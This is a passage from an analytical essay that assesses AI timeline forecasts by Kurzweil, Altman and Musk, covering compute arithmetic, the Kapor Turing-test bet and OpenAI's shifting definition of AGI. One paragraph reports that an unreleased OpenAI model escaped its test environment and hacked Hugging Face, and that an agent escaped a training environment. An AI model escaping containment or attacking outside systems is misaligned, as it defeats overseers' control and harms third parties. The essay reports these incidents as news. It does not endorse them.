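The second step is to estimate how much the brain computes. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil gives 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second. He counts a hundred trillion connections between neurons, all operating at once, which works out to about 200 calculations a second for each connection. He expected that in about twenty years, a thousand dollars would buy that much computing.

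The third step is software. In 2005 Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, that is, working out its methods well enough to copy them. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reports his argument that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. He predicted that, with both hardware and software in place, computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

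It is hard to derive exactly 2029 from these numbers. At 135 billion calculations per dollar, a thousand dollars in 2023 bought 1.35 × 10¹⁴, which is 148 times too little. Closing that gap takes a little over seven doublings, so at 16 months each, a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of a brain in about 2033. But a thousand dollars is an arbitrary budget. A million dollars would have bought the same computing power thirteen years sooner, in about 2019, and AI companies spend far more than that.

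Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain has also changed, more than his forecast date has. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he had estimated it would take "about a trillion calculations per second". If he meant a trillion in total, a thousand dollars would have bought that by about 2014. If he meant a trillion per dollar, a thousand-dollar machine would reach 10¹⁵, a twentieth of his earlier figure, in about 2027.

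### The separate calculation for 2045

Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045, sixteen years after AGI, and he reached that date by a different route. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructed the argument from the 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² (a trillion dollars) a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
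3. The computers built in one year will therefore perform at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.
4. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶, or roughly 10¹⁶ each for ten billion people.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶. A year's new computers will then perform 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil puts the singularity at step 5. He considered the early 2030s too soon, because matching humanity's brainpower would not yet have expanded our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts rightly finds this unclear. If the machines built in one year matched the brainpower of all humanity, they would surely disrupt the world, and Kurzweil's calculation doesn't show why disruption would require a billion times as much. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counts the computers built in a year when he should count all those in use,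 though the two numbers are probably similar if computers last only a few years.

The speed required between steps 1 and 5 is a more serious difficulty. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings. Fitting them into about thirteen years would require the computing power a dollar buys to double every five months. At the 16-month doubling time Kurzweil now reports, they would take 40 years, which would move the date from the mid-2040s to the early 2070s. He did expect the doubling time to shorten, and so far it has fallen from 19 months to 16.

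Kurzweil has since lowered the gain in intelligence he expects from the singularity but kept the date. In the Barcelona talk he said that by 2045 we will have expanded our intelligence a millionfold. In the 2026 interview he said "at least a thousand times". If intelligence grew in line with computing per dollar, starting from human level in 2029, a thousandfold gain would take 13 years and a millionfold gain 27, so only the smaller gain would fit the 2045 date.

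Diamandis asked Kurzweil in 2024 why the singularity should take until 2045 if AI reaches human level in 2029 and keeps doubling. Kurzweil answered that he uses the word "singularity" for something that happens to people. He said AI will pass humans in the 2030s, but people also have to merge with it, through devices in the brain far more capable than today's implants. He rejected the idea of an explosion in which AI improves itself almost overnight. His answer is a reason for a gap between the two dates, but it makes the 2045 forecast depend on brain surgery and nanotechnology as much as on computing.

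### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first in a series of long-term bets run by the Long Now Foundation. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) records a stake of $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor wrote that the machine would need to be able to communicate by text at least as competently as a person.

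Turing never specified how long the conversations should last or how skilled the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled in these details:

- A committee of three runs the test. Each side supplies one member, and those two choose the third.
- The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know.
- Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. A full session has at least three trials.
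- All four candidates try to seem human, and they may invent a life story.

Judges and foils must be people whose intelligence is not enhanced by any machine, inside or outside the body. The sensible reading is that they may not get help from a computer during the test, since a strict reading would exclude anyone with a smartphone.

After the interviews, each judge labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer must pass on both counts. At least two of the three judges must take it for a human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils. Suppose that the first two judges below take the computer for a human and the third does not:

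| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The computer passes this trial, although one judge identified it as a computer and ranked it last. It only has to be about as convincing as an ordinary human foil. The two-hour interview is the hard part, because a judge can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. The published rules don't settle whether one successful trial in a session is enough.

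In 2014 the organizers of a much easier contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test in five-minute conversations. Kurzweil dismissed the result even though it favored his side. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

The bet was still open in late 2025. That October, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance in answer to a question from Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. According to the rules of a prediction market on the same question, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation can decide the bet. The foundation expects to hold a final test in 2029 and need not hold more than two before then.

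Kurzweil could lose even if the machines are good enough. One commenter on another market, *AGI When?*, argued that no company will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, but thought Kapor might concede anyway if he believed a machine could pass. The worry is reasonable, but Kurzweil chooses which computer to enter, so he needs only one developer willing to train an AI to lie that well.

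### What speaks for the forecast

Kurzweil has held to his forecast of 2029 for 27 years, and for most of that time experts thought the date much too early. In 2000, by his account, Stanford held a conference on his prediction with several hundred AI specialists. About 80% agreed that human-level AI would come, but the consensus was that it would take a hundred years. He notes that experts surveyed in 2018 still gave an aggregate date of around 2060. Forecasters on Metaculus were predicting the 2040s or 2050s when he began drafting his 2024 book. By May 2022 they had moved to 2029, and at one point their forecast was as early as 2026, which left him, as he put it, "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

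Progress since then has also been in the direction he predicted. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-domain scale, and OpenAI proclaimed the "AGI era" more than three years before his deadline. Someone who believed Kurzweil in 1999 would have been better prepared for the 2020s than someone who believed the Stanford consensus.

He also explains why specialists were too cautious. They know the obstacles in their own field intimately, and may give too little weight to a steady external trend that keeps making old methods more powerful. In October 2014, for example, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine and was at least two decades away. Google presented a program that did it the next month.

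How much credit Kurzweil deserves for keeping to 2029 depends on why he kept to it. He thinks events have followed his schedule. But a forecaster who ignored the evidence would also have kept the same date, and Kurzweil's shifting estimates of the brain make it hard to dismiss the suspicion that he did this. Many other people have also predicted human-level AI, and with enough forecasters naming different years, one of them was likely to look prescient in 2026. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who also reasoned from exponential growth, predicted in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026).

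In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his critical book *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker points to a personal motive. Kurzweil hopes that medicine will soon extend life faster than we age, and Becker quotes him as saying that dying before 2029 "would be a setback". This personal stake may bias his judgment of the date. However, he named the year in 1999, when his survival to 2029 was a much less pressing question, and he has not moved it earlier as he has aged.

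### Does more hardware bring more ability?

The oldest objection to Kurzweil's method is that fast hardware isn't enough for AGI without the right software. His own figures support this objection. Kurzweil credits a Google cloud system of 2023 with 26 billion billion operations per second, about 1,300 times his estimate for the brain. If hardware were enough, Google would have had AGI by then, but he described the best models of the time as "encouraging steps on the road to general intelligence".

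His history of the field has examples for both sides. In 1959 a program called the General Problem Solver searched for proofs of statements by combining basic rules. With ten rules to choose from at each of twenty steps, there were 10²⁰ possible sequences. At one operation per sequence, a 1959 computer running 100,000 operations a second would have needed about 32 million years to go through them all. The Google system would need four seconds, so in this case speed alone makes the method usable.

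MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, diagnosed infections using rules that experts had written. In a 1979 trial it did at least as well as the doctors, but when its programmers corrected one mistake, they caused others. Faster computers couldn't solve this problem, which Kurzweil calls the complexity ceiling. A set of n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations that might go wrong, so thirty rules have more than a billion. Researchers got past the ceiling by using neural networks, which learn from examples and need no handwritten rules.

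Kurzweil replies to the objection that he always included software. He did, but AI Impacts found that he never compared its pace with that of hardware or measured it in years, so his argument doesn't guarantee that the software would be ready by 2029. Companies also developed the software in an unexpected way, by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text without first understanding how the brain works. His defenders can answer that cheap computing made such training possible. That seems right, and it is the main strength of his method, but correctly predicting what would drive progress doesn't make his date correct.

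### How far an error in the brain estimate moves the date

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to do what a brain does. The amount depends on how much of the brain's biology must be modelled. Reproducing what groups of neurons do takes far less computation than tracking every connection. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that simulating a brain's functions would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that copying a particular person's mind would take 10¹⁹, a thousand times as many.

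Exponential growth reduces the effect of such errors on the forecast date. If the true requirement is k times the estimate, and computing per dollar doubles every T months, the date slips by T × log₂ k months. A tenfold underestimate adds 3.3 doublings, which take 53 months, or 4.4 years, at 16 months each. A hardware date of December 2029 would move to May 2034 if the brain needed ten times as much computing as estimated, or to July 2025 if it needed a tenth as much.

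| True requirement | Delay if computing doubles every 12 months | Every 16 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the estimate | 3.3 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 8.9 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |

Even if Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing requirement is wrong by a factor of a thousand, his method gives a date within a couple of decades of the right one. If AGI arrives soon, that will be closer than the Stanford experts' forecast. But the method can't identify a specific year. To be accurate to within twelve months at a 16-month doubling time, Kurzweil would have to know the brain's requirement to within a factor of about 1.7.

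Some critics doubt that the brain's work can be measured in ordinary calculations, because it might depend on quantum effects. In *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, Kurzweil replies that no evidence supports this, and that machines can do quantum computing too.

### Whether the trend will last, and what to check before 2029

Exponential trends end, and the economist John Quiggin centered his skeptical 2005 review of Kurzweil's book on Moore's law. Quiggin (2026) republished the review in *The Singularity has been postponed*, under the line "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". That joke about a date that keeps receding fits many forecasters better than Kurzweil, whose date was thirty years away in 1999 and is now three years away.

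Kurzweil replies that the trend has already continued through several changes of technology, and that computation is still very far from its physical limits. Those past changes are decent evidence that another will come in time, but they don't guarantee it. The objection also matters much less for 2029 than for 2045. Only about two more doublings fit in before the end of 2029, so a slowdown now would barely change the hardware available by then. The 2045 calculation requires thirty doublings in a row, each much faster than today's.

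A reader of Marcus's newsletter raised a different complaint in 2024, that Kurzweil gives no signs to check before 2029. The reader called such a forecast a prophecy, since nobody can refute it until the end, and asked what Kurzweil expected to see in, say, 2026. Kurzweil does say that passing the test by 2029 required "a great variety of intellectual achievements" by 2020, and he points to victories at *Jeopardy!* and Go and to progress in radiology and drug discovery. These achievements are real, but a list drawn up afterwards can omit whatever didn't happen. He also made many dated predictions about other technologies, which are graded in a later section.

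In an interview in January 2026, Kurzweil predicted that systems resembling AGI would appear that year without convincing people, and that acceptance would widen in 2027 or 2028. The first prediction fairly describes the mixed reaction to GPT-6 Astra, but it is a weak test because people could have said much the same of the chatbots of 2023. A session of the Kapor test in 2027 or 2028 would be a stronger test, and the rules allow Kurzweil to call for one himself if he raises the money.

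## Altman's statements and OpenAI's changing definition

Kurzweil has kept one date for 27 years, while Sam Altman has put dates on AGI, superintelligence, AI agents and automated researchers in a little over two years. Between those forecasts, Altman has also called AGI a term of little use. He runs a company that is trying to build AGI, so he knows things that most forecasters don't, and he also has more to gain or lose from what people call AGI.

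Some of Altman's statements are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Others are goals for OpenAI, which a company can set without expecting to reach them. Others change what "AGI" means or how much it matters.

| Date | Event named | What he said about it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible in "a few thousand days" | Forecast |
| December 2024 | AGI | Sooner than most people think, but it will "matter much less" | Forecast and redefinition |
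| January 2025 | AGI | OpenAI knows how to build it; it will probably come within the presidential term | Forecast |
| January 2025 | AI agents | The first may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Forecast |
| June 2025 | Systems that find new insights | Likely in 2026 | Forecast |
| August 2025 | AGI | "Not a super useful term" | Redefinition |
| September 2025 | Models that do things people can't | He would be very surprised not to see them by 2030 | Forecast |
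| October 2025 | An AI research intern; an automated AI researcher | By September 2026; by March 2028 | Goals |
| February 2026 | Early superintelligence | Perhaps by the end of 2028 | Forecast |
| Early 2026 | AGI | "Basically" built; days later, only "a spiritual statement" | Redefinition |
| July 2026 | AGI | Very close | Forecast |
| August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | By the end of 2026 | Forecast that depends on his own definition |
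| December 2026 | The singularity | Humanity is on the eve of it | Forecast |

### Forecasts of ability

The phrase "few thousand days" comes from *The Intelligence Age*, an essay Altman published in September 2024, although Fortune (2025) attributes it to a January 2025 blog post. Two thousand days after the essay's publication is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032, and five thousand is June 2038. Altman called superintelligence within a few thousand days "possible" and added that it might take longer, so his forecast is compatible with any arrival date.

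Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term ending on January 20, 2029. This forecast is much better because it gives a fixed date and a probability above one half, but the event is poorly defined. According to the newsletter Enlightened Spectator, he also told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", and that some people would apply it to each of OpenAI's five levels of progress, which run from chatbots, through reasoners, agents and innovators, to systems that can do the work of a whole organization. The forecast was already true when he made it if a chatbot counts as AGI, but it could easily fail if AGI has to run an organization.

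Altman's forecast about agents was more accurate about what they could do than about their effects. Coding agents became ordinary working tools in 2025. Altman also wrote, as quoted by Futurism, that agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year, but he proposed no way to measure such a change. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a January 2025 Time article, he also expected agents to work alone for days at a time. If he meant in 2025, the forecast was too early. In August 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Secretive Astra AI Can Work for Days and Invent New Knowledge* (2026) still treated this ability as a striking feature of an unreleased model.

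Altman's most successful forecast comes from *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay in which he expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026. This forecast came true, and by September 2026 OpenAI's models had helped to solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades. As Fortune (2025) noted, the essay's discussion of self-improvement described researchers using AI to build better AI. Altman said plainly that this differs from a system rewriting its own code without human involvement.

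Altman said in the same interview that OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was (Fortune, 2025), so his forecast for 2030, taken literally, had already come true. He evidently didn't think this made the model AGI, so "smarter than a person" can't be his whole definition. He could also imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in the economy, but he didn't give a year or a way of counting tasks, which the forecast would need to be useful.

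In February 2026 Altman told a summit in New Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. In December 2024 he had told The New York Times's DealBook Summit that he expected "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence, as Heath reported for The Verge. These statements are in some tension, since the gap would be only two years if AGI arrived in December 2026 and early superintelligence by the end of 2028.

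The two dates are consistent, since the end of 2026 falls within the presidential term. Altman has moved his date closer, from within four years to within about four months, whereas many forecasters push theirs back as it approaches.

### A forecast about his own choice of words

In his year-end forecast to Time, Altman predicted both how capable OpenAI's internal system would be and what he would call it. Because he chooses the label, the forecast can fail only if he decides that it has. He could make it true on December 31 by applying the label, even if the system had not improved since August.

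The best clue to what Altman meant is a remark he made at about the same time, at a preview of Astra for important customers. According to Axios, he said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called that "a very AGI-like thing". Outsiders can check, at least roughly, whether a model has invented something that matters. But "AGI-like" falls short of AGI, and Altman didn't say what was still missing.

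Altman had been close to the claim for months. In July, he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6, the current model at the time, approached the threshold, according to 龙's article *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The same month, he told another interviewer that humanity was already in the singularity, which is usually expected to come after AGI.

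Since late November he has talked mostly about what comes after AGI. He described OpenAI's next class of models as the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). A few days later, on a podcast from the investment firm a16z, he predicted that a year of AI-assisted science could match 100 to 1,000 years of ordinary progress. He cautioned that computing power and institutions would limit the gains, since a drug discovered in weeks would still need trials and approval, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026). He also told the podcast's hosts that the next models would be able to invent a new chip or perhaps a space elevator, given enough computing power and a way to learn from results. He thought the order of such inventions very hard to predict,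 according to a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026). None of these accounts reports that he announced the system he had promised for the end of the year.

### The research intern and the automated researcher

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might totally fail to meet these goals. They are easier to check than any of his dates for AGI, because each is tied to a specific month and a recognizable job.

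OpenAI says it reached its first goal on time. In late August, IBTimes UK reported that Astra had met the company's internal benchmark for an intern. On September 29, at OpenAI's annual developer conference, Altman said that the company had reached the goal "a few weeks ago". *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, gave the announcement's only figure, saying that the company's models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help.

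That is a believable description of an intern. Nobody expects a human intern to finish most day-long research tasks unaided, and a supervisor might be content if they finished a third. But OpenAI had published no test for the goal when it announced it. The company chose the benchmark and graded the model itself, and Patwardhan gave no score for human interns on the same tasks. OpenAI met the goal by its own standard, and outsiders have good reason to think the achievement is real, but they can't tell how much of an intern's job the model can do.

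凤凰网's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a summary of the Time article, describes the same ability more generously, saying that OpenAI demonstrated a system able to do a junior AI researcher's week of work. If that week consisted of five day-long tasks in a row, and the system had an independent one-in-three chance at each, it would complete the whole week unaided once in 243 attempts. The true rate is surely higher, because real tasks aren't independent and a system that fails can try again or get help. Even so, a system with Patwardhan's success rate would probably not get through most weeks without a supervisor.

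On the a16z podcast, Altman discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human input. Sanders quotes him as saying that his confidence is "not super-high" that "nothing goes wrong for people" if OpenAI starts the full process, and that it will need limits on how fast and how far it goes. An automated AI researcher, OpenAI's goal for March 2028, is most of what such a process requires. OpenAI could therefore miss the goal by choosing to hold back, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from failure.

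OpenAI has already held back at times. After an unreleased model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Altman said in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* that OpenAI had slowed some of its frontier research and delayed a major training run. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It would help if Altman split his forecasts into the probability that OpenAI keeps going at full speed and the probability that it reaches the milestone if it does.

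### What Altman has meant by AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by an economic standard, and Altman has used at least three others. By 2023 he was comparing AGI to a median human you could hire as a coworker. In the Bloomberg interview of January 2025, he said he would use the term for a system that can do what very skilled people in important jobs do. In September 2026 he singled out the ability to invent new things.

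The day after the Bloomberg interview appeared, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Enlightened Spectator points out that the post doesn't specify which earlier definition he meant. Claiming to know how to build the equivalent of a median coworker is a much smaller claim than claiming to know how to build something that outperforms people at most jobs.

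OpenAI's latest standard is far higher than a median coworker in one respect, because most people never invent anything important. OpenAI has therefore not simply lowered its standard to suit its products. But the new standard no longer requires breadth. A system could prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades and still be unable to run a small office for a month, and by the charter it would not be AGI. The new standard also favors mathematics and science, where OpenAI's models have had their most impressive successes. This may be a coincidence, since those successes are also what made invention worth talking about.

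More importantly, OpenAI changed its account of what AGI would do to the world. In early 2023 the company had said that AGI could "elevate humanity". At the DealBook Summit almost two years later, Altman said that the world would go on "in mostly the same way" after AGI, and that many of the safety concerns OpenAI had raised would not arise at that point. In a January 2025 blog post, he turned the company's attention to superintelligence, which was now expected to bring the changes once expected of AGI. A reader who understands "AGI by the end of the year" in the 2023 sense will therefore expect far more than Altman was promising.

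In August 2025 Altman went further and told CNBC that AGI was not a super useful term because people used too many definitions. He was right, and his own definitions are part of the evidence. But he kept using the term, and in an early 2026 Forbes profile he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". The Verge's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports that he took this back a few days later, saying he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs".

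OpenAI's newest proposal does not use the term AGI. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the actual next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", and OpenAI has published its own scores.

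Perplexity has an advantage over "AGI" because two examiners with the same model and text will get the same number. But no particular value marks the human level, and the score depends on which text the examiners choose. It also doesn't cover the abilities that current definitions emphasize most, such as remembering last week's instructions. Constantin notes that the two men didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Perplexity could track progress well without helping to decide whether the forecast for 2026 came true.

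### Why his forecasts deserve attention

Altman sees OpenAI's models before anyone outside the company. When Time published his year-end forecast, he had already watched Astra at work, while the public was still using GPT-5.6. Outsiders who doubted him in August were relying on older evidence. In September he told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon".

Insiders have an advantage mainly over short periods. Someone who has seen next quarter's model can make a good guess about the end of the year, but has seen no model from 2030. On this view, Altman's year-end forecast deserves more trust than his "few thousand days" on what models will be able to do, but not on what to call the result.

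Altman also takes risks that someone interested only in promotion would avoid. He named September 2026 as the deadline for the intern eleven months in advance, so critics could embarrass him if OpenAI missed it. The company could have announced the intern that month without setting a deadline. He also corrects enthusiasts. When rumors spread in January 2025 that OpenAI had secretly made its breakthrough, he told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

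Altman often says he could be wrong. He said so about superintelligence in February 2026, and in July he admitted that he was perhaps too confident about OpenAI's progress and its upcoming models. In December he said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. This modesty is to his credit, but it would be much more useful if he quantified his uncertainty.

### The Microsoft clause

For years, the term AGI also had a legal effect. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a license to use OpenAI's technology, but the license covered only what OpenAI built before it reached AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened.

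OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the clause was meant to keep something as powerful as AGI from being controlled by one company. But it also gave OpenAI a strong bargaining position, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and was entitled to make that declaration. In January 2025, The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* suggested that, for this reason, moving away from its old definition might suit OpenAI. It added that OpenAI reportedly planned to combine its models into a single "AGI" product, perhaps to reach AGI sooner.

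The reported $100 billion profit standard would have made this harder. OpenAI was then far from such profits, and Altman said it was losing money even on its $200-a-month subscriptions.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the AGI clause in their contract in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Confirmation would, however, end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, which news reports put at 20% of revenue.

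In April 2026 they removed the trigger. The payments now run for a fixed period, whatever OpenAI's technology can do.

| Period | Who decided on AGI | What a declaration would change | What Altman said in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft loses its claim to later technology | AGI is near; OpenAI knows how to build it; the term isn't useful |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | The revenue share ends | AGI is "basically" built, then only in spirit |
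| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the contract | AGI is very close, then due by the end of the year |

### Whether his usage followed the money

If the contract drove what Altman said, he should have been keenest to call something AGI before October 2025, while OpenAI's board could still declare it. His statements of December 2024 and January 2025 fit this, but his August 2025 remark doesn't, because a negotiator who wants to use a clause has no reason to publicly call its key term useless. He may have wanted to reassure Microsoft during the renegotiation, but if the contract could have led him either to praise the term or to dismiss it, it doesn't explain much about why he did one or the other.

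The Forbes episode fits better, because a literal claim to have built AGI would have raised the question of whether OpenAI was making a declaration under the contract, and Altman withdrew his statement within days. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, responded that he didn't think "we are anywhere close" to AGI, according to AivoraAI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* (2026). Nadella also had a stake in the answer, since Microsoft would have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue if a panel had confirmed AGI.

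Altman's boldest statements came after April 2026, when the term "AGI" no longer affected the contract. Time reported that Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had passed $65 billion in annualized revenue, while OpenAI had about $40 billion, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In the same article, Altman admitted that OpenAI had made mistakes and was behind where it had wanted to be. A company in second place that needs investors has an obvious reason to say that AGI is months away. Futurism made a similar point in 2025, writing that talk of imminent AGI supported OpenAI's case for more money and computing power.

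The innocent explanation is that the models improved quickly in the same months of 2026, and an observer with no financial stake might also have moved from "not yet" to "very close". Cause and effect may even run the other way. If the term AGI had become too vague to use, as Altman said in August 2025, then two companies with billions of dollars at stake had good reason to remove it from their contract.

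He has also said things that don't help him sell shares. He told the DealBook audience that AGI would matter less than people thought. He has since delayed training, called for limits on his own products, and said that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace, as Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports. Shared limits could serve OpenAI's interests because they would also slow the rival in first place, but the pause in September applied only to OpenAI.

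Nobody can confidently separate these causes, because there are so few statements and the contract, the competition and the models all changed within a year. Money seems to explain Altman's choice of the word "AGI" better than his forecasts of ability, some of which came true. It is therefore reasonable to take the milestones seriously but give less weight to whether he calls them "AGI".

A public offering would provide a better test, though Altman told CNBC in September 2026 that he had no timeline for one. If OpenAI does go public, it will have to publish a prospectus describing its technology, and investors can sue over misleading statements in it. US law gives companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but not for forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering. Readers could then compare the prospectus's wording with what Altman told Time.

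## Musk's dates for AI smarter than any human

Elon Musk usually names a deadline and an ability, so outsiders can check his forecasts more easily than Sam Altman's forecast for the end of 2026, which depends on what Altman decides to call AGI. Several of Musk's deadlines have already passed. His forecasts are still difficult to assess because he changes the predicted event almost as often as the date.

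### The statements and their deadlines

This table shows the number of months from each statement to the end of the period Musk named. Where he gave both an expected date and an outer limit, it shows both.

| Said | Event | Deadline | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | 60 |
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 | 91 |
| November 2023 | AI that can write a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology | November 2026 | 36 |
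| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025; April 2026 | 21; 24 |
| April 2024 | AI with more "sentient compute" than all humans | April 2029 | 60 |
| May 2024 | AGI | End of 2025 | 19 |
| October 2024 | AI that can do anything any human can do | October 2026 | 24 |
| December 2025 | AGI | Perhaps 2026; within a couple of years | 12; 24 |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026; end of 2027 | 11; 23 |
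| January 2026 | AI smarter than all humans together | 2030 or 2031 | 59; 71 |
| July 2026 | AI with more intelligence than all humans together | About July 2031 | 60 |
| August 31, 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 16 |
| September 2026 | AI that beats "all fields" | End of 2027; end of 2028 | 15; 27 |

Musk made these statements in interviews, talks and short posts, and reports of them don't always agree on the event. He made the 2023 forecast at the DealBook Summit. Sato (2023), who covered the summit live for The Verge, quotes him as predicting AI that could write as well as Rowling "or discover new physics or invent new technology". A machine could meet that standard by inventing one useful device. U.Today's *Elon Musk's Astounding AI Prediction for Next Three Years Shocks Community* gives a much higher one, "smarter than the smartest human at anything". The New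 York Times, in a summary archived by News Sniffer, described AI that could solve problems like the human brain.

Reports of the August 2026 post, by contrast, understate Musk's claim. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) reports that Musk predicted AI will match or exceed people in "nearly every category of digital work", and lists fields such as accounting and customer support from a summary circulating on X. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post, which contains no list and makes the stronger claim that AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level.

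Commentators also disagree about which way Musk's dates are moving. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) says his timeline "keeps shrinking", while Marcus accuses him of quietly pushing the date back. Each is right about part of the record. In 2017 Musk guessed that AI would outperform people at everything between 2030 and 2040. By 2020 he expected AI far smarter than humans by 2025. He changed his forecast to 2029 in 2022, then back to 2025 in the spring of 2024. His dates have become later since then.

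### Smarter than one person or than everyone

Musk's phrase "smarter than any one human" can mean an AI that is more intelligent overall than any individual, even if it writes worse novels than the best novelist. Gary Marcus, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, reads the phrase more strictly to mean an AI that can do any intellectual work that any human can do, partly because Musk had used similar but slightly clearer wording on Joe Rogan's show a month earlier.

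On the all-round reading, "superhuman at anything digital" is a much higher standard, because the machine must beat specialists at every task they do on a computer. On Marcus's reading, the two standards are close, and the digital one may be slightly easier because it excludes intellectual work that needs hands, such as running a laboratory experiment.

Musk's comparisons of AI with humanity as a whole are even harder to pin down. In April 2024 he compared the "sentient compute" of AI with that of all humans. Marcus wrote that he didn't understand this and asked what sentient compute was. If Musk meant raw computing power, machines could pass humanity without being able to do anything new. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI might exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in roughly five years. According to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he then described abilities, saying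 there would be nothing that AI couldn't do better than humans, "apart from being human perhaps".

The forecasts Musk made in 2026 are consistent with each other. AI could surpass any one person at the end of 2026, everyone at digital work by the end of 2027, people in every field by 2028, and humanity as a whole around 2031. Musk hasn't presented these dates as a sequence, but together they summarize his view more fairly than a single date for AGI.

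### How far the deadline has moved

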